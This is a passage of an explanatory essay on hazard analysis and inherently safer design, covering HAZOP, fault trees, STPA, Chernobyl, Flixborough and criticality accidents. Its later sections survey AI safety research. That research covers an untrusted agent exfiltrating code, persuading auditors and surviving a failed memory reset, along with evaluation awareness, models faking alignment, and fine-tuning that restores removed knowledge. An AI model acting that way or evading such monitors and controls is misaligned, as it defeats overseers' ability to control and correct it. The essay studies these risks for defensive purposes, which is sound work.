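Fear of the boss can also interfere with learning before anyone decides whether to report. Pilots learn from a close call when they think about what they could have done to make it less dangerous. In experiments with novice pilots on flight simulators, those who had to answer to supervisors for their performance were less likely to think this way. An analysis of real incidents in NASA's database suggested the same. If the finding is right, keeping supervisors out of the exchange may improve both what the reporter learns and the reports NASA receives.

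In other experiments, messages that stressed accountability, the importance of the project and aversion to risk made business students and NASA managers examine near misses more critically. The pilots were in a different position because they were examining their own errors, and self-criticism is riskier when a superior is listening. A manager reviewing a project can find fault without admitting a mistake of their own. An organisation may reasonably hold managers to account for how they respond to near misses while protecting the people who report them.

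Bad decisions seem to be harder to learn from than slips. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that opportunities to learn were scarcest where poor decision-making had caused the incident, and that confidential reporting helped. Pierobon (2026) stresses in *Trusting the Process* that people must also expect their reports to lead to something. TWA's 1970 letter produced a notice that lasted less than six months, which would not have encouraged further letters.

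Secrecy can keep a well-understood warning from the people who need it, as it did before the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, where operators had not heard of earlier trouble at reactors of the same type. Concealment by one person can also be deadly. On 10 December 1968, at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Soviet Union, a shift supervisor had two operators transfer plutonium solution into an improvised container whose shape made a chain reaction possible. The solution went critical, the alarm sounded, and everyone left the building. The shift supervisor insisted on going back, and the radiation control supervisor went in with him but forbade him to go further. The shift supervisor tricked his colleague into leaving and entered the room alone. Nobody saw what he did there, but investigators inferred from what he left behind that he had probably tried to move the container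 or empty it into a drain. He set off another burst and died about a month later.

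## Hazard analysis before the first failure

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Unlike near-miss reporting, it can start before anything goes wrong, while the system is still a set of drawings. One small invented system is enough to show how three of the methods work.

In one example, the accident to prevent is a closed steel tank bursting. A pump feeds liquid in through one pipe, and the liquid leaves through another. A controller reads a thermometer and switches an electric heater on and off. If the liquid gets too hot anyway, a cut-out with its own thermometer disconnects the heater. If the pressure still climbs, a relief valve on top opens and lets vapour escape to a safe place.

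### Questioning every pipe

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is probably the most widely used way of finding hazards in the process industries (Feltoe, *HAZOP failure*, 2013). A team goes through the drawings one pipe at a time. They state what the designers intend to happen in each pipe, then use a list of guide words to identify possible departures from that intention. They discuss what could cause each departure, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. *HIPAP 8* (NSW Department of Planning, 2011), an Australian state guideline, places the study at the detailed design stage, when the design is specific enough to examine and still fairly cheap to change.

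Here are some of the results a team might get for the pipe that feeds the tank:

| Guide word | Departure | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No liquid enters | The pump stops | The level drops until the heater stands clear of the liquid and overheats |
| More | Liquid enters faster than it leaves | Someone shuts the outlet | Liquid reaches the relief valve, which the designers sized for vapour |
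| Reverse | Liquid flows back up the pipe | The pump stops while the tank is under pressure | Hot liquid enters the supply tank |
| As well as | Something else enters with the liquid | A supplier delivers a dirty batch | A sticky deposit coats the cut-out's thermometer and clogs the relief valve |
| Other than | A different liquid enters | A driver connects the wrong tanker | The liquid boils at a temperature too low to trigger the cut-out |

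The guide words make it hard to skip a question, but the team still has to find the answers. A team may consider "more temperature" and agree that the cut-out would deal with it, without noticing the deposit. Primatech, a company that sells services for these studies, warns that teams that choose departures by rote from a standard list will probably miss important ones. Feltoe says the team's leader is mainly responsible for the quality of the study, but adds that failings in the wider organisation can spoil it too.

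### Multiplying the failures

A fault tree works backward from the accident to its causes. The burst tank is at the top of the tree. It happens only if the liquid overheats, the cut-out fails, *and* the relief valve fails. The liquid can overheat because the controller's thermometer reads low *or* because the controller sticks with the heater on. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must happen together, provided they are independent, and adds the probabilities when any one event is enough. Adding is close to correct when the probabilities are small.

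Suppose the liquid in a tank overheats once a year, and the cut-out and relief valve each fail 1 time in 100 when needed. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 overheatings (1/100 × 1/100), so the tank bursts about once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as the deposit. Each safeguard's failure probability of 0.01 then divides into a shared part of 0.0005 and a separate part of 0.0095:

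probability that both fail ≈ 0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

That is about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times worse. The shared cause produces only a twentieth of each device's failures but about 85 per cent of the double failures. This is the common-cause failure that also defeats near-miss counts, and it changes which improvements are worth buying:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures have a shared cause |
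|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

A third safeguard adds almost nothing if the same deposit can disable it too. A filter that halved the shared part, to 2.5 per cent, would help more, lowering the figure to about 1 in 2,900.

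The 5 per cent is often a matter of judgement. Leaving it out makes the answer look much better, and the arithmetic doesn't reveal the omission. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations multiply a string of small failure probabilities, some of them the manufacturer's own figures for well-maintained parts, and then ignore the tiny result. The paper calls the effect a false sense of control.

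### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Suppose the relief valve needs regular servicing, so the designers put a hand valve underneath it. One night an operator turns the heater off, shuts the hand valve and removes the relief valve for cleaning. A fitter puts the relief valve back in the morning, but nobody reopens the hand valve, and the day shift starts the heater. The tank now has no pressure relief, although every component works.

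System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Its handbook, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), sets out four steps.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as pressure beyond what the tank can withstand. They then draw the control structure, which shows which people and equipment give and receive commands, and what information comes back. For the tank, this includes the heater's controller as well as the operators, the maintenance department and the manager who sets production targets.

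Next they take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "shut the hand valve", the results might be:

| The command is… | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
| not given | The fitter unbolts the relief valve while the tank is under pressure |
| given | The tank has no relief while the heater is on |
| given too early or too late | The operator shuts the valve before the tank has cooled |
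| in force too long or too briefly | The valve stays shut after the service |

Finally, the analysts write scenarios to explain why a competent person would turn on the heater while the hand valve is shut. Perhaps the control panel doesn't show the valve's position, the handover form has no line for it, and the manager wants the batch by noon. Each explanation suggests a remedy, such as an interlock that keeps the heater off while the valve is shut.

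A good HAZOP team could find the same problem by applying the guide word "no" to the flow through the relief pipe. But they would be working from a drawing of the pipes, which does not show the handover form or the manager.

### How much the analysts miss

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in a real plant, so researchers have to judge a hazard analysis by comparing it with other analyses of the same plant or with what happens there later.

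*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams' analyses of the same ammonia store. The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accidents. Teams that ranked accidents by calculated risk mostly agreed on the order, but those that ranked them by severity alone could reach completely different conclusions about which ones mattered. Fault tree numbers therefore seem more trustworthy for comparing accidents or designs than for stating how often a plant will kill someone.

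The overlap between two teams' lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has found half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so both teams have missed about 10. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they trained on the same examples and overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what they missed will be too low. This is a common-cause failure among the analysts. The two people at Los Alamos who approved the eleventh plate were not independent checks either.

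In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor followed a risk analysis through the construction and operation of a chemical plant. By Taylor's standard, analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examines oil and gas facilities in Indonesia and reports that teams identified safeguards better when they later repeated their studies. This suggests that repeating a study helps, but also that the first studies had gaps. The paper measures safeguards only for hazards the teams listed, so it would miss any hazard that nobody thought of.

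### What the designers knew at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could still power the cooling pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency published two reports on the accident. *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) relied on the Soviet delegation's account, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) shifted much of that blame to the reactor's design, after a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg had examined the design records.

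The reactor had two dangerous features. The first was that steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the cooling water did, so under some conditions extra boiling raised the power, which caused more boiling. The second was in the emergency shutdown. The emergency button drove the control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, and a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before it slowed down.

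The danger depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. Researchers calculated after the accident that a shutdown with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core strongly reduced the reaction from the start, while a shutdown with 7 increased it for the first eight seconds. The rules required at least 15, but Unit 4 had 8 shortly before the explosion.

Warnings had accumulated for more than ten years. On 30 November 1975, an accident released radioactive material at the Leningrad station, the first station with reactors of this type. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, but a ministry commission set up afterwards recommended work on the shutdown system. The Kurchatov Institute, which was scientifically responsible for the design, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. In February 1977, the chief design engineer proposed that an emergency signal should also drive the reactor's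 short rods up from below. Most of the reactors, including Unit 4, were never modified this way.

In late 1983, staff measured the rod defect during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. A letter about the Ignalina tests, translated on the private website Forgotten Chernobyl, puts the effect at between 1 and 3 per cent of the distance from criticality to prompt criticality, for single rods and groups of up to 24. Those numbers may have looked harmless, even though an emergency shutdown moved most of the reactor's 211 rods at once.

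The Kurchatov Institute called the effect extremely dangerous and expected that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". Engineers proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. The chief design engineer told the other stations that changes were coming, but made none. He suggested a temporary limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods, which was never added to the operating rules. Shteynberg's commission found that even this limit would have allowed a dangerous arrangement of rods.

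The inquiries give several reasons for the inaction. Many people believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never arise. The commission thought the designers had probably never calculated how bad the result could be, and adequate computer models became available only shortly before the accident. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Three state bodies approved the plant's safety report although it did not list the ways the design broke the safety rules, so nobody had to justify those departures or compensate for them.

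The operators also did not know that the rule about 15 rods kept the emergency shutdown from making things worse. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the rule was introduced after the Leningrad accident, and staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere understood it only as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core.

The IAEA's advisers still faulted the operators for going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700. The advisers are not certain what started the final surge, though they think the falling rods were probably decisive. They add that the exact trigger hardly matters, because the defect *could* have caused the accident and people had known about it for years. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced corrections, which included resetting the rods' upper stop so that each rod began 1.2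 metres inside the core.

A fault tree would normally show the emergency shutdown as a safeguard whose failure lets an accident continue, but at Chernobyl it also belonged among the causes. People had discovered this through measurements, documented it and proposed remedies, but none of them had both the authority and the motive to make the change. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is the usual pattern, and that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were well known beforehand. Their examples are subject to selection bias because they all come from disasters, but they do show that someone who can stop the work needs to read the hazard analysis.

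### STPA applied to AI

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, publish safety frameworks for managing the risks. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that these frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius therefore tried STPA on a published scenario. In it, an AI company gives research to a capable AI agent that it does not fully trust and that has access to its confidential code. Other AI models, automated checks and human auditors monitor the agent, and a staff team can shut it down.

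Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed up one, in which the agent sends confidential material out of the company. Mylius went through the commands in the control structure, found many unsafe ones, and worked out scenarios for four. In one, the staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is fine. In a third, the system orders a reset of the agent's memory, but a bug makes the reset fail, and nobody finds out because there is no check that it worked.

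Korbak and colleagues had already written a safety case for this scenario, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mylius found causes that the safety case did not make explicit, particularly human and organisational ones. But it was only a sketch and was not meant to cover everything, so this is a weak test of whether STPA finds more than other methods. Mylius says that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Mylius also had no real company's system to examine, and no second team repeated the work. The paper's nearest thing to a field result is a pilot study on ordinary software at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends a similar pilot at an AI company to compare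 the hazards it finds, and its cost, with those of the company's current methods.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, looked at how people could lose control of an AI system. They started with the simplest possible control structure, in which people send commands to a system containing an AI and receive information back, and asked how the AI could make each part of this loop fail. Other analysts can use the resulting table of prompts much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

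Several of the prompts cover false beliefs among the people in charge. They may think testing has shown the AI to be safe when the AI could tell it was being tested and changed its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness. They may underestimate its abilities, or fail to notice a distribution shift, where conditions in use no longer match those in testing. Other prompts cover what people are willing or able to do. An organisation may depend on the system too much to switch it off, or the AI may act faster than anyone can respond. People may also relax a precaution because no accident has happened yet.

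Barrett and colleagues tried their table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. But they made up the case themselves and didn't compare the table with other methods. They also left out groups of AI agents and systems that modify themselves, which are among the cases that worry researchers most.

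### Analysing a component that nobody understands

Engineers know roughly what a heater can do, but nobody can list everything a frontier model might do, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can analyse the model's hazards in advance.

Mylius replies that much of the danger lies in the system around the model, which analysts can study without knowing how the model works inside. They start from the losses and the controls meant to prevent them. They can list "the auditor approves something harmful" even if nobody can say what the model would do to cause it. Barrett and colleagues add that STPA already deals with people, whose thinking is also hard to inspect and who sometimes deceive, although they accept that an AI may differ greatly in speed and in the scale of its deception.

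This answers part of the objection. An engineer can decide that the tank needs a relief valve without knowing why the heater might stick on. But to choose the valve's size, the engineer has to know the heater's maximum output, because if the valve is too small, the tank will burst even though the valve opens as designed. Similarly, STPA can show that a company needs an auditor or a monitoring program, but whether that safeguard will be adequate depends on the most the model can do, which the control structure does not include. The last step of STPA also relies on analysts to imagine the scenarios.

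Barrett and colleagues consider the extreme case of an AI so capable that no control structure would work. They suggest the analysis could still help by showing designers that they should not build the system. They consider it an open question whether their framework can apply to AI of human-level generality or beyond, and note that no hazard analysis method guarantees a complete list of hazards.

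### Safety cases and paper safety

A list of hazards is normally an input to a safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but lost much of the method. In older industries, developers start the safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired, recording at each stage which hazards they found and what they did about them. AI developers mostly start theirs when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests have not shown it doing anything terrible. The paper compares this with aircraft,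 which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. The absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for an aircraft's safety.

Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard identification inconsistent. One influential AI proposal considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal, which engineers would ordinarily record as a hazard, counts as one only when it could do that much harm. They warn that without a systematic search for hazards, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision already made. Chernobyl's safety report, for example, was approved with its list of violations missing.

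Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high assurance if AI advances quickly. He also thinks that writing them encourages bad reasoning, so developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of the ideal, but a company that wants to release a model still has an incentive to argue that it is safe enough to release. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues, which covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, is only an illustration. Neither side has yet shown what happens when a developer applies the full method to a real frontier model.

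### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many AI developers and researchers now expect to rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that common-cause failure could undo the benefit of combining them. Ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed in the same circumstances.

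To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each combination. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like. In another, an AI does the rating according to written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

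- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in its development to pretend that it is aligned.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be little easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well on its training examples but dangerously in new situations.

The last of these threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception, Scientist AI, is a proposal to remove the hazard by design, by building systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect this design to reduce performance a lot, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

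They see more promise in pairing two techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, which doesn't require humans to be able to judge the model's answers. With either technique, a model could still behave dangerously in new situations, and nobody has shown that debate works in practice or that the two can be combined.

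Dung and Mai call the exercise exploratory, and their judgements are not always consistent. They write that the technique of iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion between AIs, but mark it as safe from both in their table. The table also records only whether a weakness is present, without estimating how often two techniques would fail for the same reason. Such shared failures made a third safeguard on the tank nearly worthless.

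## Inherently safer design

Inherently safer design removes or shrinks a hazard rather than adding devices to contain it. For example, a smaller version of the heated tank would do less damage if it burst, however its safeguards had failed.

### The explosion at Flixborough

Chemical engineers began to study the idea systematically after an explosion on 1 June 1974 at Flixborough in eastern England. The Nypro plant there oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in six linked reactors at 155°C. In March, staff had found a two-metre crack in the fifth reactor. Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that the managers decided to remove that reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The site's mechanical engineer had left for another job. Workers drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and the plant was running again four days after the decision.

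The pipe held for two months, then broke while the plant was starting up after another repair. Between 10 and 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped. It was 75°C above its normal boiling point, so it turned to vapour at once, drifted to a heater and exploded. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, reports 28 deaths, including all 18 people in the control room.

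Nobody can reconstruct the hour and a half before the explosion, because it destroyed the control room and killed nearly everyone who was running the plant. The official inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, whose flexible joints would probably fail just below the pressure at which the relief valve opened, but this doesn't explain why the pipe failed that day. Ralph King, an industrial chemist, later suggested that water had met the hot cyclohexane and boiled violently. Experiments commissioned in 2000 showed that this could raise the pressure by almost 4 bar. HSE mentions another possible cause, a fire on a smaller pipe nearby. Turney doubts that anyone will now improve on the inquiry's conclusions.

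Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, drew a lesson that holds whichever explanation is right. He gave a lecture on it in 1977 titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he points out that only a little of the cyclohexane in such a plant reacted on each pass, and the rest went round again. Most of the dangerous liquid was there because the process was inefficient. Murphy and Ackroyd write in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the same leak would have done much less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane or kept it below its boiling point, or if the control room had been farther away.

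### Four strategies

Engineers now usually sort the possibilities into four strategies. Most of these examples come from Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*:

- To minimise is to keep less of the hazardous material. A European company used to store many tons of phosgene, a poisonous gas, between the unit that made it and the unit that used it. It built a new unit that makes phosgene only on demand and feeds it straight to the next step.
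- To substitute is to use something less hazardous. Manufacturers once made acrylate esters from acetylene and carbon monoxide, with the help of a nickel compound suspected of causing cancer. Most now start from propylene, which is flammable but avoids the other dangers.
- To moderate is to keep the material in a milder form. Replacing pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water shortened the distance that a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak, by a factor of up to 10.
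- To simplify is to remove chances for error. Kletz describes two valves on different floors that took two people to operate. Moving one valve next to the other ended the risk of a misunderstanding between them.

Hendershot contrasts these with three kinds of added protection. For example, a string trimmer has no blade to guard. On a lawn mower, the metal deck over the blade protects feet just by being there, a switch stops the blade when the user lets go of the handle, and a careful user wears steel-toed shoes. Reliability usually decreases in that order. AIChE (2014), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the aim as equipment that "can't" do harm, as opposed to people who "don't".

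Inherently safer design has its greatest advantage against errors that nobody has foreseen. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, observes that engineers can estimate how often a familiar part fails, but cannot give a meaningful probability to failures they have never imagined. Hendershot describes such a failure at a plant that made methyl isothiocyanate. For more than 20 years, operators had left a heated pipe full of waste after each transfer, as their procedures required. One weekend the pipe burst in an empty building. Laboratory work revealed a previously unknown chemical reaction that required water, a closed pipe and a faulty steam regulator at the same time.

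Storing less of a hazardous substance can make a mistake in the risk analysis easier to survive and correct. Suppose one plant stores 50 tonnes of a poison behind safeguards that should fail once in 10,000 years, and another stores 50 kilograms behind a single safeguard that should fail once in 10 years. Each expects to release an average of 5 kilograms a year, so by that measure they are equally safe. Now suppose the analysts overlooked something that makes both releases 100 times as frequent. The first plant will lose all 50 tonnes about once a century, possibly without warning. The second will lose 50 kilograms about ten times a year, so its staff will notice the mistake within weeks and, if they can survive a leak of that size, correct it.

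### Vessels that discourage a chain reaction

Plants that process uranium and plutonium provide the best long record of an industry changing its equipment in this way. These plants often dissolve the metal, which can then go critical in far smaller amounts than it would as a solid lump. Workers often stand within arm's length of the equipment, unlike the crews of critical experiments.

The shape of the vessel matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A cylinder of radius *r* has 2/*r* units of side surface for each unit of volume, however long it is. Halving the radius doubles the side surface per litre, and a narrow enough column of a given solution stays below critical at any height. Flat, thin tanks work too. Engineers call such shapes "favourable geometry". McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the solution that went critical in a large horizontal tank in Idaho in 1959 contained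 about 31 kilograms of uranium-235. A sphere of solution would have needed only about 1.2 kilograms to go critical.

Their review lists 22 accidents in process plants up to 1999, which killed nine people. Thirteen happened in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. All but one involved solutions or slurries. Sorting the listed dates by period gives these rates:

| Years | Accidents | Accidents a year |
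|---|---|---|
| 1953–1956 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1957–1965 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 1966–1999 | 6 | 0.18 |

The review describes the fall after the mid-1960s as roughly tenfold. This slightly overstates the improvement because it measures from the worst years; counting from 1953, the fall is about sevenfold. The figures also aren't adjusted for how much material the plants handled. Still, the fall is large and has lasted. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (NCSD Education Committee, American Nuclear Society, 2020) gives 1999 as the year of the last reported accident anywhere.

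Before their first accident, in 1953, the Russian plants had used vessels of unfavourable shape almost everywhere to maximise production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. Several other changes in the same years may also have reduced accidents. Plants hired specialists whose only job was to prevent them, researchers published tables of critical masses, the first national standards followed in the mid-1960s, and senior managers began to pay attention. McLaughlin and colleagues mention the lesson about vessel shapes first in one passage, but in another they attribute the fall in accidents to standards and management attention, without mentioning the vessels. No plant combined new vessels with old management, so it isn't possible to tell from the record how much of the fall was due to the vessels.

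Later accidents show more clearly how a vessel's shape prevents a chain reaction and where that protection fails. On 30 September 1999, three workers at Tokaimura in Japan were preparing a uranium solution. Their company's licence called for narrow storage columns, but the drain under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, so it was awkward to fill the product containers from it. The workers instead poured the solution into a wide tank with a stirrer. It went critical during the seventh batch, and two of them died. The same 45 litres would have been far below critical in the columns. Stopping the reaction took about 20 hours. According to the licence, such an accident was not credible.

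At Novosibirsk in 1997 the workers used the right tanks, but the tanks, which were supposed to be 100 millimetres thick, had bulged to as much as 132. The plant had also switched to more highly enriched uranium than the tanks were approved for, without consulting the regulator. Because nearly all the equipment was thought to have a favourable shape, the building had no way to measure uranium in the solutions passing through it. A crust had been building up for years. The tanks went critical six times in just over a day, though nobody received a significant dose.

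McLaughlin and colleagues warn that favourable vessel shapes make an accident less likely but not impossible, and that enough such vessels close together can always go critical. Trusting a safer design may also create a danger, as at Novosibirsk, where confidence in the design had led staff to drop the measurements that would have shown it was failing.

### Hazards that move

Removing one hazard can create another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or flammable gases. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons, which don't burn or poison people but turned out decades later to damage the environment. Some home refrigerators now use a flammable gas again, isobutane, but need as little as 120 grams of it. Hendershot also describes replacing a toxic, flammable solvent with carbon dioxide, which then has to be kept at high pressure. A design is therefore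 inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and designers have to reassess the whole system after each change.

The 1970 accident at Windscale in England shows how hard the new hazard can be to see. Engineers had put a U-shaped trap 25 feet deep below a vessel to stop contamination from flowing backward. Plutonium solution passed through the vessel in batches too dilute to go critical. But some solvent had got into the vessel, and because it was lighter than the solution, the trap kept it from draining, perhaps for as long as two years. Each batch left a little plutonium in the solvent, until 39 litres contained about 2.15 kilograms. The burst of fission that followed was small, and the two people in the plant received low doses. Even after investigators had identified the vessel, they needed a transparent plastic model to work out how the liquids were arranged. McLaughlin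 and colleagues note that the trap, a safety feature, contributed directly to the accident.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of AI models

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI research gives too little attention to designing hazards out. In the most developed attempt, a form of minimising, developers remove text about dangerous subjects from a model's training data.

The usual alternative is to train a model on unfiltered data, then teach it to refuse dangerous requests or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Neither method lasts well if other people can retrain the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters (the numbers set by training) and cannot recall every copy afterwards. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training) can restore the lost ability at negligible cost, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein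 Language Models* (2026).

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would resist tampering for longer. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, they searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed all of these, a little over 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a second program, in the last stage of training, to restore harmless documents that the word list had flagged. The two-step filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

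The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. But when the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, as a search tool might, the models could use it. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

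A fact left out of training is therefore harder to restore than a suppressed one, but a model connected to a search engine may be able to look it up. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test. A far more capable model might infer some of what its developers had left out. Filtering can remove a body of knowledge, but it is much less clear what data developers would delete to remove a tendency to deceive, which is closer to the concern of alignment.

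The harder dangerous knowledge is to separate from the rest, the more useful ability a model loses when developers remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology by filtering Wikipedia. Removing only the biology articles left some of the knowledge in place, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain it. Removing those as well took away other knowledge the model should have had. The paper's method instead steers biology knowledge into a chosen group of parameters, which developers can then delete. For the same amount of biology removed, it preserved more general knowledge than filtering did, and it was more robust to mislabelled articles. Developers can also keep versions with and without those parameters and give the complete one only to trusted users.

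Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens because filtering whole documents can discard good text along with bad. *DETER* (2026) reports that token filtering improves this trade-off, and that the effect strengthens with scale. It also cites evidence that safeguards can be substantially less durable under stronger fine-tuning settings than earlier studies reported. O'Brien's figure of 10,000 steps is best read as the resistance measured against one set of attacks.

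### Predictors in place of agents

Substitution would mean replacing AI agents, which pursue goals by acting, with systems that do something less dangerous. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one such system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is the design without goals that Dung and Mai assessed.

People express wants in their writing, and a model trained to imitate that writing may pick them up. To address this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from the research organisation LawZero and several universities, proposes training data that separates claims about the world from records of what somebody said. "I must not be switched off" would enter the data as a sentence that someone wrote, and the Predictor, the core of the system, would have to explain why it was written. The Predictor would learn to estimate how probable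 a statement is, given all the evidence.

A second precaution guards against predictions that make themselves true. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will fail, and this causes a run on the bank. Training that rewarded the predictor for being right would also reward it for causing failures. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the remedy, "consequence-invariant training", in which the Predictor can forecast the effects of an action but gains nothing in training by causing them.

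The support for all this is so far mainly theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues formally that the conditions that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. This argument depends on training coming close to the ideal it describes. Dung and Mai's expectation that the design would lose a lot of performance is also a judgement, and a measured comparison with an agent of similar size would be better evidence than either.

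Even a perfect predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, ask how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees cover goals arising inside the Predictor and do not prevent people from building it into an agent. The hazard would then come from the surrounding program rather than the model, but at least someone would have chosen the goal and could read it.

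Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other people build. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and fixed thresholds determine whether the patch goes ahead, waits for a human, or is withheld. This could be valuable, but the agent is still there and the guardrail could fail. In Hendershot's terms, the guardrail is an active safeguard, like the switch on the mower.

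### Limiting access and reading the reasoning

Developers can also moderate an agent by limiting its permissions. An agent that can read a company's email but not send any cannot email out the company's secrets, whatever it is trying to do. This works even if nobody understands the model, and developers know from the start that the agent will not be able to answer email either. People who want an agent to run errands tend to grant it whatever permissions the errands require, so they are most likely to loosen the limits where agents are most useful.

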